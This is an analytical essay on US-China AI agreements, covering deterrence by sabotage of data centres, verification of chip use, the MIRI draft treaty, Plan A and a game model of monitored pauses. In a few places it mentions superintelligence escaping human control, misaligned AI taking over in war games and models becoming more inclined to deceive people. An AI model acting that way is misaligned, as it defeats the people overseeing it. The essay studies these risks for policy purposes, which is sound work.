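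China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. But Bessent said China had ordered few while it tries to build its own chips. The rule could nevertheless slow Chinese developers that relied on rented chips.

Experts disagree about how such controls affect the talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, who thinks tighter controls will make technical safety talks harder. Triolo criticises Anthropic for not explaining how deeper cooperation on safety would survive the controls it favours. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact.

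The chip rule did not stop Xi from calling for more communication on AI safety, so a dialogue this modest can probably survive such controls. Chip controls would matter more in negotiations over real limits, because access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer that China wants. The exchange would be awkward to arrange because China could keep chips already delivered even if it later broke the pact, and the United States could stop further deliveries in a day, much as it restored sanctions on Iran.

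### Durable because it asks for little

A party can hardly cheat on an agreement to exchange views. At most, it could hide an incident that it should have reported, and without a definition of an incident, it could always deny that it had to report it. A shift in power also gives neither side much reason to leave, since membership requires so little of them. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow lasted for the same reason.

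Even so, governments can let talks lapse without breaking a promise, as they did after Geneva. And if a Chinese or American laboratory were about to gain a decisive lead, the September agreement would not slow it down. The channel is mainly useful for preventing a war that neither side wants, which makes it worth having even if AI development continues at full speed.

### Restraint by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed a much harsher form of loose restraint. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

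The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts with a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That state could use the AI to dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they would rather disable the project than wait. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

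The rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort they could bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone plans it. They suggest ways to make it safer, such as building large data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on how attacks would escalate, and sparing data centres that only serve ordinary customers. A stricter version, in which a common body shares control of off-switches, would be a tight regime.

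The plan's great attraction is that it needs no trust and no treaty. But sabotage mostly returns a cheater to where it started, and Iklé thought that too weak to deter. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 1 unit and success is worth 50. If *p* is the chance that sabotage stops it, the bid pays as long as:

*(1 − p) × 50 > 1*

Rivals' attacks would have to succeed more than 98% of the time to make the attempt unprofitable. If an attack also destroyed data centres worth 10 units, the required success rate would fall to about 82%. More destructive attacks therefore deter better, but they also carry a greater risk of war.

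### Seeing a bid and recognising it

A state can threaten only a project it knows about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence services may concentrate on data centres and miss a sudden advance in algorithms, or may see a threat where none exists. Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Adam Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a serious bid for superintelligence would need so many chips and people that a capable intelligence service could find a way in.

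That is probably true of the leading companies today, which rent chips from one another and compete for staff. It is less certain for a state project designed for secrecy. Western intelligence services badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until a defector described it.

States would also have to recognise when a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research largely by themselves and each generation builds a better one. Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, so no test or launch marks its start. Waiting until it begins may also be too late. If automation made research ten times faster, two months of unnoticed work would equal 20 months at the normal pace. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants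 to halt the race to superintelligence, argues for an earlier threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold can deter without being perfectly sharp, and that governments can clarify it by talking to each other. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to do so. But American officials would have to discuss which US projects China might justifiably attack, and they have been unwilling even to discuss limits.

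Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is truly making a bid. Intelligence services detect 90% of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

*(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%*

Nearly three alarms in four would be false. A cautious government could wait for stronger evidence, but it would miss more real bids for dominance, and it might not dare to wait if it believed its rival was weeks from succeeding. Governments usually have time to argue about an inspection mistake under a treaty, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could lead to an attack on an innocent project.

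### Disabling a project without starting a war

*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether sabotage could stop a determined state for long. Past attacks on nuclear programmes give this doubt some support. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing of its reactor by starting a secret programme. An AI developer that kept copies of its model elsewhere could recover even more easily, though it would need enough surviving chips to continue training.

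Repeated small attacks might work better than a single large one. A saboteur who could set a project back by two months, every two months, would keep it from advancing. But each attack would reveal a weakness, which the defenders would then repair. The plan also calls for companies to protect their models from thieves. Good protection against thieves would often keep out foreign saboteurs too, so both countries would have to leave their most valuable projects partly exposed for the threat of sabotage to last.

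In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, criticise the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on a forecast. MAIM also rewards speed, because a state that finishes its project before its rivals notice may no longer have to fear them.

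History makes such a threat between great powers hard to believe. States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could respond with a nuclear weapon. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but both held back. The United States and China can now each destroy the other's cities. A limited cyberattack is a more believable threat, but an AI project can recover from one.

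Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race, not from their proposal. They argue that a government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent control over it will consider sabotage whether or not strategists have named the idea, so it is safer to establish thresholds and lines of communication beforehand. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support part of this argument. They list preventive war among the main risks of a race, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. They also think that, together with cooperation, "carefully crafted deterrence measures" could be one alternative to racing.

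This reply gives a convincing reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would keep states from racing. The recommended preparations, such as shared thresholds and agreed rules about targets, would also require much of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A widening lead

Unlike most agreements, MAIM exists to stop shifts in power, so it does not collapse just because one country begins to pull ahead. It could work well for a time between two countries that can watch and disrupt each other's projects. It becomes dangerous when the weaker country expects to lose that ability. If American companies were moving their most advanced work into sites that China could neither watch nor disrupt, Chinese leaders might decide to attack while they still could, on weaker evidence than they would otherwise demand.

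The November chip rule pushes in that direction if it works, because it is meant to widen the American lead. Bessent has called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Neither government has publicly accepted that the other may sabotage its AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when the ABM Treaty restricted their defences against each other's missiles. By then, each had for years faced an arsenal it could not expect to survive, and both could count the other's launchers by satellite.

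## National control with mutual inspection: the MIRI draft and Plan A

In 1972 the superpowers only had to count missile launchers, which their satellites could see. If two rivals each kept an AI programme but promised to limit it, they would have to count each other's chips, many of them in ordinary-looking buildings, and find out what the chips were computing. Two American research groups have worked out in some detail how they might do this. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, would let AI keep improving under inspection but postpone superintelligence until 2040.

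### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out a scheme in which a state would declare which models its large data centres train or run, and with what code and data. Inspectors would then have three jobs. They would check that the declared work produced the models the state describes, and that those models obey the rules, for example by staying under a size limit or passing a safety test. They would also check that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did. Finally, they would search for data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that the state had not declared.

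At known data centres, the method resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium:

*unexplained work = work the chips did − work the state declared*

Inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips did from the number of chips and measurements such as power use. If a state had five million chips and inspectors could measure their computing only to within 5%, the amount unaccounted for could equal 250,000 chips running full time. To exploit that margin, the state would have to take a little computing from many buildings and combine it, which is slower than training in one place and creates traffic between sites that monitors might notice.

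This calculation leaves out hidden chips, whether in one cluster or spread over many small sites, and the meters would not detect a better algorithm.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of checks. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
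|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own work | Unsolved technical problems; a state may distrust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors measure activity and rerun samples of the declared work | Inspectors need sensors and computers that both sides trust |
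| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through protected channels | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Governments that wanted a treaty next year would have to rely mostly on people to verify it. They could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation, but the technical layers are much less ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues' Oxford report is only slightly more encouraging, as it allows a few years of serious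 effort to develop ways of verifying rules at data centres.

Six layers also offer less protection than one might expect. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a sensor in one building cannot show what happens in another, so detecting a hidden data centre depends mainly on informants, interviewers and spies. On the same assumption, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because a state can weaken all three at once by limiting the secret to a small group, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Hidden data centres are therefore the weakest point, and the instruments that researchers are now developing will help least with detecting them.

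A state might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, so that the other members would not need a long argument about what the state was hiding. Presuming that a state that refuses is hiding a violation would sometimes be wrong, as it would have been about Iraq in the late 1990s.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers expect that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is deliberately low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.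 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many operations as the cap would allow.

To enforce the cap, members would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them all in monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to pass the lower threshold but about four years to reach the banned level. A hidden cache of 50,000 would reach the banned level in 11 hours and could do nearly 800 times that amount of computation in a year. The draft therefore guards well against small-scale cheating, but stopping a state with a large hidden cache depends on finding the chips.

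Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored buildings, at least until tamper-resistant features in the chips could do some of the checking. People could keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that use from training.

If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the 16 exempt chips could do after five years what almost 3,900 can do today. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Their draft therefore forbids research that would advance general AI or make the treaty harder to verify, but exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training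 runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had broken the research ban.

These research limits are probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a handful of people can develop an idea without a large building or a noticeable amount of electricity. A list of human researchers will also cover less of the field as AI systems do more of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can largely automate its own development, a treaty has to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would require more invasive inspection. They see this as a reason to act early.

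The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections. A two-member council could act quickly, for example by lowering the cap after a breakthrough, but it could also deadlock.

If only the United States and China paused, other countries could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both stopped. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and offer security and access to permitted AI to those that joined. Like the ozone treaty's trade bans, these measures would put states that stayed out at a disadvantage, and they have a fair chance of working if the United States and China are both members.

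Penalties would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the offending project by other means, after a dispute procedure intended to prevent needless attacks. This disruption amounts to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, but inspectors would supply some of the evidence, which should reduce false alarms.

The draft does much less about a member that openly leaves, since its chips would still be on its own soil and in working order. If members had dismantled their chips and chip factories, a departing state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep the benefits of today's AI, and they admit that the balance may be wrong. They also foresee leaders weighing the danger of another country's covert project against the danger of abandoning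 the treaty and building superintelligence themselves, so suspicion of a covert project could end the agreement even if no such project existed.

### Plan A

Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. The group calls the plan a recommendation and presents it as a story that runs to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, rejects the common complaint that it sets up a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check.

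In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. Both governments put auditors in the few factories that make advanced chips and send every new chip to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the rival can inspect. They trace older chips through sales records and by looking for buildings that use very large amounts of power. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team estimates this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. He expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would cost perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

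AI then continues to improve up to a limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models and post logs from their research data centres online as the work happened. They would keep customers' conversations private and would not release model weights. Kokotajlo thinks this is safer than monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or convince a few officials that a dangerous experiment was harmless. In 1990, Iraq planned to exploit such a gap between inspections. With open logs, foreign governments, academics and rival companies could raise an alarm, and the rivals would have a commercial reason to look closely.

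Plan A's most unusual feature is that each country could disable the other's data centres built after the deal. The plan includes this because the world would have much more compute by 2033, so a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take about a month. The chips could stop working unless the rival kept sending them codes, a simple version of chips that enforce rules themselves. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo would do both, in case one failed.

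These measures would not cover the chips that each country already owned. If all the measures worked, a breakdown would leave the two countries with roughly the compute they had in 2029, plus whatever they had learned since. This would limit the damage, but Iklé's objection to restoration as a deterrent applies here too.

### Half a million hidden chips

Plan A assumes that each government will cheat if it can. In one branch of its story, the Chinese Communist Party hides a data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. At the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents in open use, roughly half of them for AI research and development, so the hidden project has about 1/200 of the computing power used in open research.

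The authors think this is too few because compute is a main driver of AI progress. Their conclusion depends heavily on how strongly compute drives progress. As a rough calculation, suppose open projects running at full speed could reach a dangerous capability in one year with 100 million chips. The hidden team would need 200 years if progress were proportional to compute, but only about 14 if it rose with the square root of compute, because ideas matter too and extra chips bring diminishing returns.

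| Hidden chips | Share of 200 million | Years needed if progress is proportional to compute | Years needed if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 8 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 33 | 6 |

The lower rows matter because the authors think China could divert more than 500,000 chips. Their 80% interval is that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, which leaves about one chance in ten that it could divert more. Their central figure was about 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that someone would find the project later. Astral Codex Ten reports that their model gives somewhat more than a decade for the full 1.5% that tracing might miss, a figure between those in the table's two columns.

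A secret breakout in the first few years therefore looks unlikely if the tracing works as well as the plan predicts, but the risk looks much higher over the plan's full decade. Waiting would also make cheating harder in some ways. The open stock would keep growing, and a commenter on the project's launch post points out that most chips may fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project would also need a secret supply of new ones.

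Kokotajlo also argues, to people who find these estimates too optimistic, that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months because they have far more chips. Today's race would then be even more dangerous than it looks. This is a strong argument for preferring Plan A to a race, but it doesn't show that Plan A would be safe, because the open projects would be holding back while the hidden one would not.

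Some missing chips may not belong to any secret project. Kokotajlo worries that because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. In that case, even if it wanted a deal, it could not prove that it was hiding nothing, and American officials would assume it had a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls well or repeal them.

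### What open research gives a cheat

Under Plan A, a hidden team could read about every new training method as soon as the open projects used it. If published work supplied half the progress the team needed, the 14 years in the table would shrink to 7, and the 6 years to 3. Kokotajlo accepts that a covert project would probably get much of its progress from the open ones.

The plan's main defence is to slow algorithmic progress and let open projects advance mostly by adding chips, because a hidden team can copy algorithms but not chips. Regulators would also adjust the pace so that the open projects stayed ahead without helping the hidden team advance too quickly. This is sensible if regulators can slow algorithmic progress. Openness might help them a little, since a company that must publish its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. But researchers like to publish, and being first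 can still be profitable. According to a comment on the launch post, one of the plan's authors has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

Another commenter proposes nearly the opposite, with Chinese and American officials working permanently in each other's AI laboratories and only vetted researchers allowed to learn of advances. That would keep new methods from small groups and most other countries. But as a reply on the same page notes, the two governments most able to run covert projects would then both know of any breakthrough, and each could use it secretly.

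The MIRI draft would not feed a hidden project in this way, because it stops the research instead of publishing it. But with everyone else stopped, even a slow hidden team would eventually pull ahead. Plan A raises the same objection to destroying the world's chips and chip factories. It argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under its own terms but might give it a large one in a world that had given up advanced computing. The commenter who had suggested destroying the chips replied that governments serious enough to do so would probably find a covert project and bomb it.

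Plan A protects against a hidden project by keeping honest states ahead with openly held chips, but those chips would also speed up a race if the deal collapsed. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder" and would ban new data centres while letting algorithms improve, so that states would need time to build if the deal failed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but prefers to add chips because states can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Davidson's version looks weaker against secret cheating, since better algorithms help the hidden team too, but stronger against an open breakdown, unless we can count on governments to destroy Plan A's new data centres.

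### Deciding what is too dangerous

Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, doubted that governments would disable each other's data centres. If China broke the deal and the United States disabled China's data centres, China could do the same in return, and both economies would suffer badly. China might bet that the United States would not accept that damage. Kokotajlo replied that the off-switch is meant to be this damaging, because governments would be tempted to use a less damaging one in disputes over tariffs. He said they would still use it if they feared losing everything.

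This may be right for an obvious bid for domination, but the threat to disable data centres becomes less believable every year. As economies come to depend on AI, carrying it out would do more economic damage, and as the stock of compute grows, any race after the agreement broke down would be faster. Kokotajlo concedes that if an American company announced that it had made superintelligence safe, other governments might let it go ahead because the danger seemed too small to justify wrecking the economy, and the company might be wrong.

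Plan A has no procedure for joint decisions about anything less alarming. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company developing AI that keeps learning on the job, which could make existing safety methods ineffective. American officials would see it in the logs and object. If the Chinese regulator disagreed, the two governments would argue and the United States might threaten tariffs, but the work would continue if that failed.

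A critic on the launch page describes how this could go wrong without anyone meaning to cheat. In the critic's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter and write to an American agency, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time talks with India make progress, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to deceive people, and several heads of government would have to agree to give up something their companies use. The critic doubts that this kind of oversight could slow progress more than twofold, and has more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and factories.

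The story also shows how officials could explain evidence away. Each sign is ambiguous, and each government has a reason to accept the harmless interpretation because the method makes money for its companies. Inspectors who see everything can still disagree about what it means. Kokotajlo calls mistaken approval by regulators the project's "number one concern". He argues that open research at least gives regulators better information and more time than a race would, and that anyone who finds the remaining risk unacceptable should support a complete shutdown. That is a fair point, but it is no reason to leave out a procedure for handling disputes. For example, the parties could agree in advance to pause a new method for 90 days whenever a major party objects. Governments would sometimes abuse this rule, but it would stop a disputed method from spreading while they argued.

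A change of government could undo even good decisions. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two games, the players limited compute without opening up research and made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The project's own staff designed the games, so the results are weak evidence about how often a deal would succeed, but they show ways it could fail.

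### Terms the leader would accept

The United States would lose much of the advantage that its compute gives it under both proposals. Scher and colleagues say their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Plan A lets the United States keep more chips than China throughout, but allows companies in other countries to catch up with the best American models. American companies would also publish their research and put new data centres within China's reach, in Mongolia. A president would struggle to defend those terms in Congress, especially the location of the data centres. Kokotajlo says he would accept other host countries, or coded chips alone.

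China is behind, so it should find an enforced tie attractive. But Kokotajlo suspects that its leaders still believe time is on their side and will want a deal only when they see that they cannot catch up. By then the United States may feel too far ahead to need one. The Baruch Plan had a similar timing problem. Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at only 5–20%.

They argue that the leading country would also gain from a deal. Racing could produce an AI that nobody controls, provoke a war, or let a company or a president use AI to take over the country. These are good reasons for most Americans to want a deal, but they may not persuade a government that trusts its own companies and thinks it can win. The current administration rejects even far weaker limits.

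Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have started with domestic rules in the United States. For instance, the government could require leading AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, instead of roughly half for each. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. Chinese developers copy so much American work that they would slow down as well, and American negotiators could then ask China to match a limit the United States had already adopted. This seems a better opening than Plan A's sudden grand bargain, because the United States would not have to trust anyone and could reverse the rule if China raced ahead.

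### Spying, access and doubt

Two governments that liked the terms might still fail to agree on inspections. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a host that fears spying limits what inspectors may see, which leaves the other side less sure what the host is doing. If the other side then demands more access or relies more on its spies, the host's fear grows. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security explains why some deals never begin, while Daley's loop suggests how an existing deal could get worse over time even if neither side violates it.

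Suppose a Chinese data centre trains commercial models in one hall and runs military software in another. China admits inspectors only to the commercial hall. American analysts cannot account for the power the other hall uses, so they ask for access to it. Chinese officials conclude that the Americans are after military secrets, and they also restrict visits to other sites. Within a year, both sides could be preparing for the agreement to break down, even though neither has trained anything forbidden.

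The MIRI draft is more exposed to this danger at the start, because it relies on on-site inspectors until less intrusive devices are ready. Plan A reduces the danger in research data centres, since a company that has published its methods has fewer secrets for inspectors to steal. But it leaves the data centres that serve customers private, and those customers are likely to include armies and intelligence agencies. Plan A also requires each country to tell its rival where all its chips are, and in a war the rival could use that information as a list of targets.

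Better monitoring devices could reverse this loop. If a monitor revealed only whether a data centre's work matched its declaration, a host could safely allow it in more buildings, and the other side would have less reason for suspicion. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and China and the United States might each suspect that the other's designers had left a secret weakness in a chip's security features. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest external devices that both sides vet, with small computing clusters under joint guard to analyse the data. Companies and governments could build prototypes and test them against attack now, before any treaty. If they wait until a crisis, negotiators will have to choose between inspectors who may see too much and devices that have not been tested against cheating.

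## How long a verified pause can deter cheating: a game model

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them early enough to make cheating a bad gamble. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring this would take during a pause in AI development, and whether two rival countries would pay for it. In the main example, they would do so for almost 19 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to them.

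### Four outcomes

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind in AI. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, which gives four possible outcomes. Each country's payoff for an outcome is a number that represents how much it values that outcome.

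| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | C | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not answer in time (unanswered breakout) | T | 3.2 |
| Both advance (race) | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | S | 0.6 |

These numbers come from assuming that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and loses both in a catastrophe. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and they share control equally, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40% and each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A lone cheat faces a 20% risk but wins all the control, so it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

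Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

Suppose monitors would expose a cheat at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months before the cheat overtakes its rival. If findings arrive at random, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*), where e is about 2.718. After a timely finding, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. A cheat therefore gets T if nobody finds it in time and R if somebody does, and cheating does not pay if:

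*e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C*

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters:

*m ≥ ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R)) ÷ w*

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The window is 12 months when the pause begins, so *m* has to be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detection within the window is only 32%, but this is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

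The countries also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them η (the Greek letter eta) per unit, and Gan sets η at 27. Since the pause is worth C − R = 1.5 more than a race, neither country will spend more than that:

*m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η = 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056*

As the window gets shorter, the minimum amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating rises, while the maximum acceptable amount stays the same. The two are equal when 0.383 ÷ *w* = 0.0556, at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, no acceptable amount of monitoring is enough to deter cheating.

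Even when both conditions hold, the countries may race, because racing is each country's best choice if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### A shrinking window

If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. It would take that long because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader, and diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Each month, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own, much slower research.

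The pause stops capability research, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that started cheating two years into the pause would have 16 times the compute and do its own research four times as fast. Diffusion would be no faster than before, so the catch-up time would fall by about half instead of three-quarters.

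| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the pause is barely better than racing at month 18 and worse by month 24. The window passes the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Governments that compared only their best models would miss this, because the gap between those models would not have changed.

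A fixed standard for inspectors would also go out of date. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a covert project would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but too slow a year later, when the follower could overtake in 8.6 months. The parties could schedule faster inspections from the outset, or agree to restart development before the follower could overtake too quickly for inspectors to catch it.

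They could also try to stop the window from shrinking. In Gan's example, the follower's own research needs only about 1.7% as much compute as the leader has, roughly the scale of the larger covert projects that Plan A warns about. But the window shrinks only if the cheat's research capacity keeps growing. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden project could not double its compute every six months, and the window would stay at 12 months or more unless the project's algorithms improved. Gan's deadline therefore matters most if a state can cheat inside its declared data centres or has a secret supply of chips.

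### What moves the deadline

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The other country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
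| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The calculation covers a three-year pause. Its result cannot exceed 31.8 months, because a party that started cheating later than that would not pull ahead before the scheduled restart. Plan A's pause would last five years, so its monitoring would probably have to become much cheaper or faster during that time.

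To restart, a country that had paused for a year would have to reassemble teams and move chips back from other work. Each month of this delay, which the main example sets to zero, would shorten the workable pause by about four months.

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. Gan assumes it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises C to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The benefit would outweigh a rise of up to 27% in monitoring costs. But inspectors would have to confirm that the work was safety research. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, regulators would find that very difficult, so companies should have to publish most of their safety research instead. Publication would remove much of the reason to disguise capability research as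 safety work, though a covert project could still read any useful methods that were published.

Another way to extend the pause is to reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of agreement by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. In Gan's example, terms that cut the breakout payoff from 3.2 to 2.9 would shorten the critical window to about 4.3 months, and the pause could hold until about month 31.

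Near-equal rivals would find the pause harder to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months by its own research alone. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for unless the price fell by more than a third. If the two were also level in capability, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead, and the outcome would depend on how big a lead must be to be decisive. A pause could never start if six months of full-speed progress were enough, but it could hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took 12 months' worth.

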